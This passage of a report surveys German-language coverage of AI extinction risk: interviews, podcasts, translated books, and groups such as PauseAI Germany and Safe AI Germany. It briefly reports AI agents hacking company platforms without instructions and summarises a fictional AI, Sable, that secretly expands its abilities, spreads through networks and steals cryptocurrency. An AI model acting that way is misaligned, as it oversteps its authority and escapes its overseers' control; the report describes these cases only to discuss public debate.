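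A good part of the conversation has little to do with extinction. Leahy describes people who fall in love with chatbots or believe they have awakened a soul in the machine, and he knows of 13-year-old girls who talk to an AI boyfriend for five hours a day. He would regulate such products like alcohol or gambling, and calls them a separate problem from superintelligence. The video's 36,997 views are therefore a slightly high estimate of how often viewers encountered the argument about human extinction.

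### How selling AI affects the message

Everlast AI interrupts the conversation twice to advertise. In the first break, after Leahy's answer about the plug, the interviewer recommends the company's free WhatsApp channel. The second comes about 40 minutes in, just after Leahy says that the big AI companies plan to replace all human labour. The interviewer presents a seven-hour course on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saying that most people are still wasting their time with ChatGPT and that viewers could now gain a huge competitive advantage.

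Everlast AI uses Leahy's complaint to attract viewers and then offers them the service he complained about. The video begins with Leahy recalling that when he sold AI to companies, their bosses asked only how many workers they could fire if they bought the product. In the video's description, Everlast AI offers to install AI systems that will bring in revenue and "save entire positions".

Combining the warning with the advertisement is less contradictory as a business strategy than it looks, because both depend on the claim that the newest AI is far more powerful than most people realise. Leahy himself urged viewers to spend an afternoon with Claude Code to understand how far AI agents had come, though he also called it as addictive as gambling and admitted to having lost a weekend to it. A company that sells AI services has a reason to tell people that AI is powerful and that they are late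 to adopt it, but no particular reason to tell them that it is harmless.

After a frightening interview, viewers might support a ban, avoid AI, or learn to use it before their competitors do. A consultancy earns money only from the last response. A commercial channel would therefore probably welcome alarming claims about what AI can do and be less interested in political remedies.

The interview supports the first half of that expectation better than the second. The headline is dramatic and the adverts play on the fear of falling behind, but Leahy had about as good a chance to make his case as he would have had on a channel with nothing to sell. The interviewer asked him directly what he wanted from politicians, gave him time to explain the ban, raised serious objections, and disclosed that he partly counts himself among the optimists.

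A dramatic headline isn't good evidence of commercial bias, either, because anyone who competes for attention online has a motive to write one. acTVism Munich, which sells no AI services, gave the Soares interview a German title with the claim that superhuman AI "would kill us all".

The commercial interest may show more in the choice of subjects. In autumn 2026, Everlast AI's DEV Community page had eight recent articles. Three were about robots' hands and sense of touch. The others covered a Navier–Stokes proof that took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, a new OpenAI model, the coordination of 1,200 AI agents, manipulated language models and the end of work by 2035. No title mentioned human extinction. Eight headlines are a small sample, and articles may differ from videos, but they suggest that Everlast AI covers Leahy's subject only occasionally.

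Other sellers may gain nothing from talking about the danger. The two founders of Digitale Profis, who call themselves Germany's number one YouTubers for AI, promise on the training site Golem Karrierewelt to make AI understandable and useful for everyone, without jargon. They say that more than 130,000 people learn from their videos. They present AI as a way to make everyday life and work easier, which suits customers who are nervous about the technology. Everlast AI addresses business owners who worry about their competitors, so a little alarm is useful in selling to them.

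### Podcasts that explain superintelligence

The Federal Agency for Civic Education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, bpb) is a German public body that produces material on politics and society for schools and the general public. In autumn 2023 it recorded an episode on AI for a podcast series that compares science fiction with reality. The guest was Eva Wolfangel, a journalist who has written about AI for more than a decade. The host, Jöran Muuß-Merholz, began with *QualityLand*, a satirical novel by Marc-Uwe Kling in which a character who might be a prophet or a conspiracy theorist explains superintelligence to the clueless hero.

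In bpb's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the long version of the conversation, Wolfangel took the recent progress seriously. She gave the example of a trick question about how many animals Moses took onto the ark. People tend to answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Earlier language models made the same mistake, but the newest ones no longer did, which had surprised researchers. Some researchers at Stanford had told her that nobody could plan more than six months ahead. But she did not think more general AI would automatically lead to humanity's downfall, and thought people often conflated the two.

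In the short version of the bpb episode, Wolfangel said she found it not very realistic that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, mainly because she could not see where it would get a motivation of its own. Von Wendt would reply that it needs no motivation beyond the task people give it. Neither Wolfangel nor the host raised this standard answer in the short version's discussion of superintelligence, so a listener new to the subject would have heard only the objection.

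Deutschlandfunk, the national talk and news station of the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio, has covered the subject several times. In January 2026, *Frankenstein oder Diener der Menschheit?* (2026) ("Frankenstein or servant of humanity?") said that AI was improving ever faster and might one day be more intelligent than people in many respects, and asked whether such a superintelligence was an opportunity or a risk. The accompanying picture, which showed the letters "AI" in a bear trap, leant towards risk.

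A longer treatment followed in October with the second season of *Tech Bro Topia*, a podcast about Silicon Valley's beliefs. In the press release *Neue Podcast-Staffel ab dem 22. Oktober* (2026), Deutschlandradio promised six episodes on how AI became a "techno-religious project", which some see as humanity's saviour and others as the gateway to the end of the world. The makers also wanted to show how broad the resistance to AI had become, from lobbyists who want regulation to environmentalists and technology workers, and how much their aims differ.

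Two episodes are directly relevant to existential risk. *Wie klug ist es, unsere Existenz in die Hände einer Künstlichen Intelligenz zu legen?* (2026) looks at the utopian and even religious ideas behind the dream of superhuman intelligence. The other, "Alle tot" ("everyone dead"), lasts 37 minutes. Deutschlandfunk's page for it, *Angst vor dem Weltuntergang* (2026), says that some experts fear a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, while others suspect that the calls to stop are simply PR. It also asks which Silicon Valley ideologies shape the debate.

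For the season, the team interviewed people on both sides, including Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for the paperclip example, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The critics included Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation and the historian of ideas Émile P. Torres. The season's focus on ideology can help explain why people believe in a danger, but it doesn't settle whether the danger exists.

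ARD and Deutschlandfunk also have regular podcasts entirely about AI, *Der KI-Podcast* and *KI verstehen* ("understanding AI"). Both cover AI in general rather than focusing on existential risk.

Smaller podcasts cover AI risk through their own specialities. *Wild Wild Web*, which tells stories from the internet, has an episode on Harry Potter and the AI apocalypse. The two are connected through Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, whose Harry Potter fan fiction introduced many readers to his ideas about rational thinking. *Knowledge Science*, a podcast on AI and data, discussed a safety test of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The test examined an existing model rather than a hypothetical one, but it can show only how that model behaved under the test conditions.

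The science podcast InterSpaces covered the subject in a 46-minute episode, *AI Risk and Safety Landscape* (2026). The cognitive scientist Benjamin Paaßen from Bielefeld and the neuroscientist Elizabeth Herbert from Munich talked to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström about what "risk" and "safety" mean. The makers note that nearly everybody agrees AI should be safe, but that people disagree fiercely about which risks count. The episode has an English title and description, so it probably reached an academic audience more than a general one.

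The episode *Singularity* from digital kompakt, a business podcast with three new episodes a week, is at the optimistic end of the coverage. The guest, Lars Jankowfsky, discusses the opportunities and risks of a future in which people merge with AI. The conversation also covers medical research, robots, the energy supply, the future of capitalism and travel between planets. It treats the danger from AI as one of many changes that business people might want to prepare for.

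### Podcasts that question the warning

In autumn 2026, several German-language shows discussed the AI apocalypse within a few weeks of one another. By then, many focused more on who profits from saying that AI could escape control than on how it might do so.

Übermedien is a media criticism site with paying subscribers. In *„Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten“* on 8 October 2026, its podcast host Holger Klein talked to Eva Wolfangel about the wave of AI risk coverage. Übermedien attributed the wave to three events. AI agents had hacked another company's platform without instructions in July, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the UN Security Council about their own technology, and a former Anthropic researcher had claimed that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

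Wolfangel told Klein that the media kept spreading the AI companies' own story. In her view, the companies use fear mainly for marketing and pretend that their systems are too powerful to stop, when "of course we can stop them." But she sounded less relaxed than in 2023. If the companies carry on like this, she expects their systems eventually to hack critical infrastructure or destroy something else that people depend on. She said this is not inevitable, because governments could simply ban it.

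Her practical conclusion is close to Leahy's. Both think that AI companies are doing something dangerous, that people can still stop them, and that a ban is a reasonable way to do it. They disagree about whether the damage could include human extinction and about how sincere the companies' warnings are. On sincerity they differ less than it seems, since Leahy also accuses technology bosses of telling the public one thing and investors another. The explanation that such warnings are marketing fits a company director better than it fits Leahy, who campaigns against the companies' main goal.

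A day after Übermedien's episode, the podcast *Dissenspflege* ("cultivating disagreement") asked almost the same question. In *Gefahr oder Geschäft* ("danger or business"), Schleidgen and Wolkenstein (2026) suspect that AI bosses' warnings make their models interesting, since a machine that might destroy humanity might also defeat cancer. They discuss who would benefit from stricter regulation and whether a superintelligence might develop moral rules, a hope Daniel Kehlmann based on Kant. They distinguish this speculation from dangers they consider present, such as military AI and possible threats to critical infrastructure.

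Swiss television shifted the focus further, from AI that escapes control to the people who control AI. In November 2026, the presenter Barbara Bleisch talked to the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff on *Sternstunde Philosophie*, SRF's philosophy programme, about what really threatens us in the AI race. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, Mühlhoff (2026) names the growing links between technology companies and the state, the use of AI to sort people into categories, and fascist tendencies around influential figures in the industry. These dangers would remain even if nobody ever built a system that escaped control.

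Richard David Precht, a philosopher and bestselling author, is probably the best-known person discussing the subject. He has a weekly podcast, *Lanz + Precht*, with the television presenter Markus Lanz. In July 2026 the two discussed the downsides of AI. The Cologne tabloid Express focused its report, *„Steile These“* (2026), on a bold theory of Lanz's about the next US election.

Two weeks later, Precht was more explicit about loss of control as a guest on another podcast, *Apokalypse & Filterkaffee* ("apocalypse and filter coffee"). The host, Markus Feldenkirchen, brought up an OpenAI system that had carried out hacking attacks on its own and compared it to a street thug. According to Express' *„Enormes Gefahrenpotenzial“* (2026), Precht replied that he had "no Terminator fantasies" and did not fear that an evil AI would become ever more independent and enslave humanity. He considered cultural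 decline the greatest danger, because people would have plenty of information but no longer connect it with their own experiences. He was also horrified by the enthusiasm for AI weapons, which he would outlaw like nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Yet Precht also said that nobody knows exactly how AI learns, and that people may at some point be unable to control it. That is close to what von Wendt and Leahy say. He rejects only the film image of AI as an evil machine, which they don't hold either, but a listener could easily think he had dismissed the whole idea of losing control.

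### Newsletters and messaging channels

It is unclear whether any German-language newsletter is devoted mainly to AI existential risk. Outsiders could easily miss one, since a group may send a newsletter to a few hundred addresses without keeping a public archive. Writers with wider interests do cover the subject in their newsletters.

Stefan Pfeiffer's blog on digital topics has an e-mail subscription. In *Superintelligenz vs. KI-Apokalypse*, Pfeiffer (2026) discusses the AI apocalypse with Lars Basche, at a time when Donald Trump was renaming AI "superintelligence" and AI companies were warning about their own products. In the illustration, which Pfeiffer labels as satirical exaggeration, a figure in a suit shines a torch at a small, harmless cube, which casts the shadow of a huge robot on the wall. The torch is decorated with a steeply rising share price. The caption reflects Pfeiffer's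 suspicion that the fear is staged and that whoever holds the light earns money from it.

Everlast AI's WhatsApp channel works much like a newsletter. The company had run it for more than a year by the time of the Leahy interview, and promises free daily updates on AI, robotics and the future. Followers don't have to register or show their names, so signing up is easy, but a follower count would show little about who they are. The channel lets the company keep in touch with people who might later buy a course.

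### How the outlets compare

Few of these outlets have a published figure that helps estimate their reach. The table lists the useful figures alongside two measures of what is typical on YouTube.

| Outlet | Kind | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everlast AI, interview with Connor Leahy | Commercial | 36,997 | Interview from mid-2026, day of count unknown | Views of one video |
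| Digitale Profis | Commercial | More than 130,000 | Undated | People who learn from its videos, by its own account |
| "Cafe Cringe" and similar podcasts | Entertainment | Hundreds of thousands | 2025 | Views |
| Largest channels in YouTube's report on Germany | All subjects | More than 1,000 channels | 2022–2025 | Channels with over a million subscribers |

If every view of the Leahy interview came from a different German-speaking adult, it reached about one in 2,000 of them. The real share is lower because some people will have watched in several sittings. The figure for Digitale Profis would be about one adult in 580, but that is an audience for lessons in using AI, and the figure doesn't show whether any of them heard about extinction there.

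The 75-minute conversation with Leahy, whom Everlast AI describes as the best-known voice warning of superintelligence, has 36,997 views. That is a substantial audience for such a long conversation, though it looks modest given that description. If the average view lasted only ten minutes, total viewing time was more than 6,000 hours. Public lectures and discussion evenings, where von Wendt also makes his case, would need many full halls to match that total.

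General outlets have the advantage of reaching people who weren't looking for coverage of AI. *Lanz + Precht*, which some people follow for the politics, or Deutschlandfunk, which they follow for the news, may be where they first encounter the idea that AI could cause human extinction. These outlets often present the idea with a reason to doubt it, and less often explain fully why some researchers believe it. Dedicated outlets like von Wendt's can develop the argument over many posts and videos, but they mainly reach people who were curious enough to look for it.

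Everlast AI falls between the two. Its regular viewers come for news and business tips, so Leahy had over an hour to persuade people who would not visit a blog about AI risk. The channel offered viewers WhatsApp updates and a Claude Code course, neither of which would help those he persuaded to bring about the ban he had asked for.

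## Where do people concerned about AI risk meet and talk?

People persuaded by Connor Leahy to support a ban on superintelligence could join PauseAI Germany, a volunteer campaign that had 101 members in January 2026 and brought about 90 people to the Brandenburg Gate in November. Effective altruism groups and AI Safety Berlin hold discussion evenings, while Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) and several city groups train people for research or policy work. All of these groups are small, some people take part in several of them, and most of the groups work in English.

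### An evening in Hamburg

EA Hamburg, the city's effective altruism group, holds monthly evenings with talks, workshops and discussions at Bucerius Law School, a private university. Karl von Wendt led one called "What we can and must do about AI risks". He thought awareness of existential risk was slowly growing in Germany and the EU, and that people who learned of it would want to know what an ordinary person could do. He had no ready answer and invited the group to work out what to advise such people and what its own members would do.

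Five people signed up, probably including von Wendt. Two more answered "maybe", and two said they couldn't come. The five sign-ups would have just met the minimum the group had set for a different evening, about raising people's happiness through biology and technology.

On another evening, von Wendt asked whether uncontrollable AI was really an existential risk or whether he and others who feared it were caught in a hysterical bubble. Seventeen people signed up, including a group of three who were coming for the first time, out of curiosity. This was probably in late 2022 or early 2023, since one commenter had not yet tried ChatGPT. Excitement about ChatGPT may explain part of the difference in sign-ups, but the question may also have mattered. People who doubt the danger can enjoy arguing about whether it exists, but they have little reason to attend a discussion of what to do about it.

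These numbers are only a rough guide to attendance. Signing up took one click and required no account or e-mail address, so people could easily sign up and then not come, and regulars could come without signing up. AI was only one of the group's subjects. A talk on futures that contain vast amounts of suffering had two sign-ups.

Between meetings, members of such groups can chat on the Slack workspace of EA Germany, the national organisation. Only people with an account in the workspace can read the messages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the conversation concerns AI.

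Vienna and Zurich also have effective altruism groups, but it is unclear how many of their members are mainly interested in AI. The communities have personal links across borders. For example, the director of EA Switzerland used to organise the group in Aachen and now advises SAIGE.

### AI Safety Berlin

AI Safety Berlin deals only with AI. Its meetups are for people who work on the technical side, policy, advocacy or field-building, and newcomers are welcome. The April 2025 meetup took place at the offices of Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. The programme, which GuyP posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, set aside 45 minutes for a talk and questions, then time for anyone to announce or pitch a project, and nearly two hours for conversation. People could therefore also use the evening to find collaborators or a job.

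The speaker, Markov, planned to describe three ways AI could do harm: people might misuse it, its goals might not match human values, or human influence might gradually erode. In the last case, people could lose control of important institutions through a series of decisions that each looked sensible. Unlike von Wendt's usual scenario, this one doesn't require an AI to resist anyone.

AI Safety Berlin sends announcements through Telegram, Signal and WhatsApp, and has a separate community chat where members can talk to one another.

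A few people also come across AI risk at general technology events. The July 2026 festival of 1E9, a technology community and think tank in Munich, included an English-language workshop advertised as a discussion of advanced AI "without science fiction". 1E9's *AI Safety* (2026) lists the two most pressing technical problems as alignment and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI will read. Companies already have to deal with prompt injection, so the workshop could interest people who would not attend an event about human extinction.

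### Learning to work on AI safety

The training groups want their members to do research or policy work on AI. Frankfurt AI Safety invited people to join projects from April to December 2026. Participants could write explanations of AI safety, repeat important experiments, or test AI models for safety failures. The group expected the projects to produce videos, reports and research papers. Experienced professionals could join as mentors.

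AI Safety Saarland developed a research incubator that matches participants with mentors for a project. Its founder, Manon Kempermann, also organised a talk with Anthropic that more than 300 people attended. That is a large audience for one of Germany's smallest states, but some may have come because Anthropic is famous and a desirable employer.

Aachen and Tübingen also have AI safety groups. Some local organisers have had outside funding. The founder of AI Safety Aachen, for example, received a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose influence critics of effective altruism object to.

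Jonathan Mannhart, who organises a local group, wrote on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, that there is often a gap between attending a reading group and meeting people who could help with a career change. Evander Hammer, who has organised AI safety courses in Germany, wrote there that people had discussed a central German organisation many times over the years.

### Safe AI Germany

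Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician who had helped run Epoch AI's FrontierMath test of AI's mathematical ability, started Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026. In an announcement on LessWrong dated 15 March, she argued that Germany has plenty of talent but doesn't direct it towards AI safety. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics account for 35% of German master's degrees, the highest share in the EU, where the average is 25%. Nearly all of the best graduates then take ordinary industry jobs. Wang thinks this is because they lack the background knowledge and support to do anything else.

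Her numbers show that Germany has many potential recruits, but they don't show that many of them would want the work or find a paid job. Robert Kralisch of AI Safety Camp, the research programme von Wendt once attended, thinks German culture discourages people from taking risks with their careers. Other supporters say that people who want to work on AI safety often move abroad.

SAIGE held the launch on 4 March as a one-hour Zoom call in English with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot Impact's *Launch* (2026) lists 15 minutes for introducing SAIGE and half an hour for conversations in small groups. By 2 February, 148 people had registered, rising to 194 later that month and nearly 300 in the end. It is unknown how many joined the call, but registrations for a free online event usually exceed attendance. Registration was open to anyone in the world.

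Wang also reported 69 "mentorship applications" for the spring incubator, of which SAIGE could accept 22. These probably came from people offering to supervise projects rather than people seeking training. *Incubator (Spring 2026)*, a notice for prospective participants, gives a deadline of 22 March, a week after Wang published the figure. Her Manifund page had listed an earlier deadline for mentors, 26 February, and one researcher mentioned applying "as a mentor". If this reading is right, SAIGE had more would-be mentors than it could use, which is impressive for an organisation two months old. The number of trainees is unknown.

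At the time of the announcement, Wang was paying for SAIGE herself. She had asked for donations on Manifund, where a project receives money only once it reaches a minimum. In February she had the minimum lowered from $50,000 to $5,000. Several donors described their gifts as small or tiny, and it is unclear how much the appeal has raised.

Wang was SAIGE's only full-time worker for its first six months, with help from volunteers and advisers. By October 2026, Johannes Koch had joined her. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, lists a "Fellowship for Safe AI Germany" under 2026, apparently as a project it supports, without a sum. According to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* (2026), SAIGE has been running a three-month online incubator and plans a residential fellowship in Berlin. It has also helped set up new groups in Frankfurt,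 Bonn and other cities.

In the Manifund appeal, Wang described three ways SAIGE could fail. She might burn out, which might stall the project. Participants might not be good enough for the leading safety organisations and return to ordinary technology jobs, in which case the money would have been wasted. The name might also put off the people she wanted. Germans usually associate *Sicherheit* (safety or security) with industrial standards or data protection, so an engineer might take "AI safety" for dull compliance work.

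Wang's answer to the last problem was to begin with reliability engineering and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified). She hoped these topics would appeal to what she called the "TÜV mindset", after the organisations that inspect German cars and machines, and then lead people to existential risk. This could work well for recruiting engineers, but some may stay with the familiar problems, so the number of people in the incubator would not show how many worry about extinction.

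### PauseAI Germany in the lobby register

PauseAI Germany, part of an international movement, wants to change the law. It joined the German parliament's lobby register, a public list of organisations that try to influence the Bundestag or the government, on 28 January 2026. Its register entry, *PauseAI Germany* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), lists 101 members as of 19 January, all individuals rather than organisations. For 2025 the group reported no donations, membership fees, lobbying expenses or paid lobbying staff. Seven people lobby for it, including its leaders, Benjamin Schmidt and Simon Skade.

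PauseAI could have been active despite the zeros. Volunteers can write to members of parliament without spending anything, and the international organisation runs the movement's Discord server, a set of online chat rooms, and lets national groups apply for small grants. The figures also cover the year before PauseAI registered. Its website now has a donations page and a shop, so the accounts for 2026 may look different.

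PauseAI demands a ban under international law on developing superintelligence. Governments could lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would license the training of AI systems above certain technical thresholds. Independent experts would test systems before release, and countries could check on one another. PauseAI wants Germany to press for such a treaty in the EU and at the United Nations.

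The wording has hardly changed since the first registration, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026). The ban PauseAI proposes goes further than the group's name suggests. It has no end date and might never end if the public remained opposed, whereas the open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months.

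### From a ministry to the Brandenburg Gate

People concerned about AI risk demonstrated in Berlin before PauseAI registered. The organisers of *AI-Safety Protest Berlin*, who wrote their invitation in English, complained that an international summit had given very little time to AI safety. The agenda they described matches that of the February 2025 Paris summit. The protesters met at Invalidenstraße 44, then the address of the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport.

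PauseAI held a rally in Berlin in mid-September 2026, after the heads of large AI companies warned about superintelligence. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why concern about AI brings only a few people onto the streets", 2026) called it one of the first of its kind in Germany.

Part of the answer may be that many people who have heard of the danger still think as Schmidt did when he was a computer science student 10 or 12 years earlier. He thought that superintelligence was possible but at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, others would deal with it. He changed his mind about two years ago while working with AlphaFold 3, a successor to the specialised system that von Wendt considers safe. Schmidt saw it as a sign of how fast AI was advancing,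 and he gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist.

The rally at the Brandenburg Gate followed on 1 November, the day before the government's annual digital summit. About 90 people attended, according to PauseAI Deutschland's press release *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Von Wendt, one of the speakers, said the problem was not KI (AI) but "MD", short for *menschliche Dummheit* (human stupidity), such as racing to be the first to build an uncontrollable AI.

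PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers in London in February 2026, compared with 90 in Berlin, although the UK has fewer inhabitants than Germany. It called the march the largest protest ever to focus on AI. In Amsterdam, PauseAI (2025) counted around 25 people in December 2025, slightly more than in Berlin relative to national population. Both protests had a more specific target than the one in Berlin, though. The London marchers went to the offices of AI companies, and the Dutch protesters wanted ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence.

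By November, PauseAI Germany had 15 local groups and said it had grown considerably. It gave no new membership figure, and in August the register still listed the January figure. It also said it had been in contact with more than 100 Bundestag offices since January. If each office belongs to a different member, that is about one in six of the 630 members, but "contact" could mean anything from a long meeting to a brief email exchange.

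PauseAI supporters can talk on Discord and WhatsApp. PauseAI also has a newsletter, which may well count as a German-language newsletter devoted mainly to AI risk.

Other organisations have begun to campaign for a halt. In August 2026 WeMove Europe, which runs petitions on many political subjects, called on the EU to stop the development of the most powerful AI systems until people's safety is assured. *KI sollte uns dienen, nicht den Tech-Milliardären!* (2026) ("AI should serve us, not the tech billionaires!") begins with an AI from Meta that hacked a real company. The petition also calls for stricter data protection, legal liability for AI companies, and AI that serves the common good. Someone could sign because they dislike billionaires or worry about their data, without having thought about extinction. This makes it easier to collect a large number of signatures, but the total doesn't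 show how many signatories are concerned about extinction.

### The same people in different groups

Evander Hammer organises the AI Safety Collab course in Germany, according to his 1E9 speaker profile, and is one of PauseAI's seven registered lobbyists. Simon Skade, who leads PauseAI Germany with Schmidt, was on SAIGE's list of speakers in February 2026. Von Wendt has led discussions at EA Hamburg and spoken at PauseAI's rally. This overlap is unsurprising with so few people involved, but adding up the groups' members would count some people twice.

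The groups' aims can conflict, however. SAIGE counts getting a job at an established laboratory as a success, and its definition seems broad enough to include the companies that build the most advanced AI. PauseAI wants to ban what several of those companies are trying to do. A researcher could consistently support a ban while trying to make AI safer from inside a company, but might hesitate to protest outside a future employer's office.

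### Who takes part in English, and who in German

| Group | Main purpose | Language of its invitations and public material |
|---|---|---|
| EA Hamburg | Discussion | English |
| AI Safety Berlin | Discussion | English |
| Frankfurt AI Safety | Training | English |
| SAIGE | Training | English |
| PauseAI Germany | Campaigning | German |

An invitation in English affects who comes to an event, even if people there speak German. English suits students, researchers and software developers, who read about AI in English anyway. It also makes the event accessible to foreigners in Germany who speak little German, such as the many who work in Berlin's technology companies. It is more likely to exclude older people and those without a university education, who may know some English but not enough to follow an argument about alignment.

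This is a small loss for training, because most AI safety research is in English and the jobs require it, but it is more serious for public outreach. Martin Milbradt, who organises the Berlin community, wrote on Manifund that he would like material and outreach in German. Wang agreed that outreach works best with German, and said SAIGE had 12 volunteer translators but needed central staff to make full use of them.

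PauseAI publishes its press releases, demands and answers to common objections in German, because it has to persuade members of the Bundestag and their voters. But one of the six people it offered journalists for interviews at the digital summit, the Berlin safety researcher Alex McKenzie, was available only in English.

### How many people are active?

PauseAI's count of 101 members is the most precise figure, but members paid no fees in 2025, so joining may have required little more than agreement, and some may never have come to a meeting. But people can also help at a rally or write to a politician without becoming members. The figure also predates most of the events of 2026 that brought AI risk into the news.

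The size of a chat group is an even weaker guide. PauseAI's website has an open link to its WhatsApp group, so journalists, opponents and the merely curious can join. Many members of any large chat never write, and, as with YouTube subscriptions, people who lose interest rarely leave. The number of people who wrote in the past month would be a better measure, but the groups don't publish it.

Going to a rally takes an afternoon, so the 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate are better evidence of commitment. But some were probably friends of the organisers or passers-by who stayed, and committed supporters in Munich or Cologne may have stayed at home because of the long journey.

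If each of PauseAI's 15 local groups has 5 to 10 regulars, that is 75 to 150 people. The AI safety groups in Berlin, Aachen, Saarland, Tübingen and Frankfurt, together with SAIGE and the effective altruists who are mainly interested in AI, might add another 100 to 200. Allowing for people who belong to several groups, the number of regular participants in Germany is probably in the low hundreds.

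## How much of the German material comes from English?

Most German-language material on AI existential risk takes its main arguments from English-language authors. It includes translated books and interviews, German introductions to English texts, and new work by German authors who rely mainly on English sources. The German contribution is largely in stories, local politics and criticism. These conclusions are based on a few cases, because there seems to be no count of the whole field.

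### Translated books

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that made superintelligence a widely discussed subject, appeared in German in 2014, the same year as the English original. Suhrkamp, a leading German publisher of literature and philosophy, published Jan-Erik Strasser's translation as *Superintelligenz*. The subtitle changed from "Paths, Dangers, Strategies" to *Szenarien einer kommenden Revolution* ("scenarios of a coming revolution"), dropping the word "dangers".

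Strasser also translated Bostrom's essay collection *Die Zukunft der Menschheit* ("the future of humanity"). In one of the six essays, which fills 40 of the book's roughly 200 pages, Bostrom argues that preventing existential risks should be a global priority. Three of the others are about improving human beings through technology and whether that threatens their dignity.

German readers waited longer for a translation of Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The English edition came out on 16 September 2025, and a German online bookshop lists it with a warning that it is not in German (Yudkowsky, 2025). Droemer kept the English title for the German edition, which the Catholic news agency KNA reviewed as a new book a year later.

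The delay may have helped the book, because AI agents had broken into real systems by the time of the German review. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a fictional AI called Sable, which secretly extends its own abilities, spreads through company networks, steals cryptocurrency to pay for chips and finally sets off research into lethal viruses. In *Maschine gegen Mensch* ("machine against human"), Linß (2026) found it oppressive how much of Sable's behaviour resembled reality.

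### A translated interview

acTVism Munich warns at the top of its German transcript of Lee Fang's interview with Nate Soares that the text may not reproduce the original word for word. The warning is justified. At one point Soares describes an AI's drive to pass a "Parent-Test", which means nothing in German and is probably a mishearing of "apparent". Anyone who compared the text carefully with the recording would probably have noticed it.

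A wrong speaker label does more damage, because it attributes one of the most important steps in Soares's case to the journalist, Fang. Fang asks how politics could cope with an opponent that isn't human. The next paragraph is plainly Soares's answer, but acTVism Munich also gives it Fang's initials. In it, Soares says that people tried leaded petrol, saw the harm it did and got rid of it, but that they would have no second chance with a superintelligence that had escaped from the laboratory.

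Soares talks about an AI's "drives", meaning unintended tendencies left by training. In the German transcript, this is sometimes *Antriebe* and sometimes *Triebe*. A *Trieb* is an instinct or urge, and Freud used the word for the sexual drive. Readers who are told that AI has strange *Triebe* may picture an animal, and then find it easy to share Eva Wolfangel's doubt that a machine could have a motivation of its own.

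The German transcript keeps most of the argument. Readers learn that Soares expects AI to kill people out of indifference rather than hatred, and that developers can read every number inside a model without understanding what it will do. The transcript also translates the book's title as *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a version Droemer did not use.

### German introductions to English texts

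A writer has more freedom when introducing a text than when translating it. A Freie Universität Berlin library page titled *AI 2027* introduces the American scenario of the same name, published in 2025, in which companies build superhuman AI within a few years. The page has a short German summary above an untranslated English extract and a link to the full text. German speakers can learn from the page what the scenario is about, but they need English to read the scenario itself.

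The German summary also changes the emphasis. In the English extract, the writers deny wanting to "hype" AI, defending themselves against the charge of overselling the technology, while in the summary they don't want to stir up panic. The summary mentions a "dramatic race" for supremacy in AI and a more cooperative alternative, but leaves out that AI kills nearly everyone in the race ending, so a student who read only the German would have little idea why the scenario frightened people.

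The German introductions to Yudkowsky and Soares's book also differ. According to the blurb on the bookseller's page, the book explains why conventional AI regulation is bound to fail, while KNA's introduction to its review says the authors argue for more regulation. Both descriptions are defensible, because Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt backed by the major powers, comparable to nuclear weapons treaties, which would be a form of regulation but much stricter than the ordinary kind.

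Linß also writes that, according to the authors, a hostile takeover by a superintelligence will certainly happen. In context, this prediction reads as conditional rather than fatalistic, because Linß has already reported their demand to stop developing more powerful AI, with extinction as the danger if nobody does. The book's title also begins with "if".

### Counting the sources

The published interview between Heil and von Wendt cites five sources, all in English: a list of questions and answers by Yoshua Bengio, a paper by Bengio and colleagues, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and a video from the Future of Life Institute. It cites Bostrom's book in the original, although the German translation had been out for ten years.

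The conversation itself is only slightly more German. Heil and von Wendt name ten other people, eight of whom work mainly in English. The other two are the columnist Sascha Lobo and Goethe, and neither has an entry in the references. Von Wendt mentions Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, the ballad in which a sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom fetch water and then can't stop it. Many Germans know the poem from school, and it illustrates a badly specified goal at least as well as Bostrom's paperclip example.

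One interview with five references is a tiny sample, and probably not a typical one, since von Wendt belongs to an international community that writes in English. A German newspaper columnist would presumably cite more German texts. A second count, from the EA Forum, also leans towards English. The forum's tag for posts in German or about the German-speaking community lists 16 posts, all with English titles, and only one, a debate about eating meat, is marked as being in German.

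An author can cite English sources and still ask a German question. On 31 October 2026 the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a circle named after a Social Democrat prominent in the peace movement, published *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* ("the fallacy of the protective counterforce"; Fersen, 2026). The essay discusses the idea that a country needs its own super-AI as protection against an enemy's. Fersen objects that this idea assumes people can control their own system, but a machine that could defeat the enemy's would not necessarily obey its owners.

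The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Fersen relies on for the state of the technology, found that current systems can't yet cause a comprehensive loss of control but are getting better at some of the necessary skills. English-speaking critics of an AI arms race have made similar points to Fersen's. The German contribution is to bring these points to readers who have argued about deterrence since the missile debates of the 1980s and may not otherwise be interested in AI.

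### Why volunteers translate

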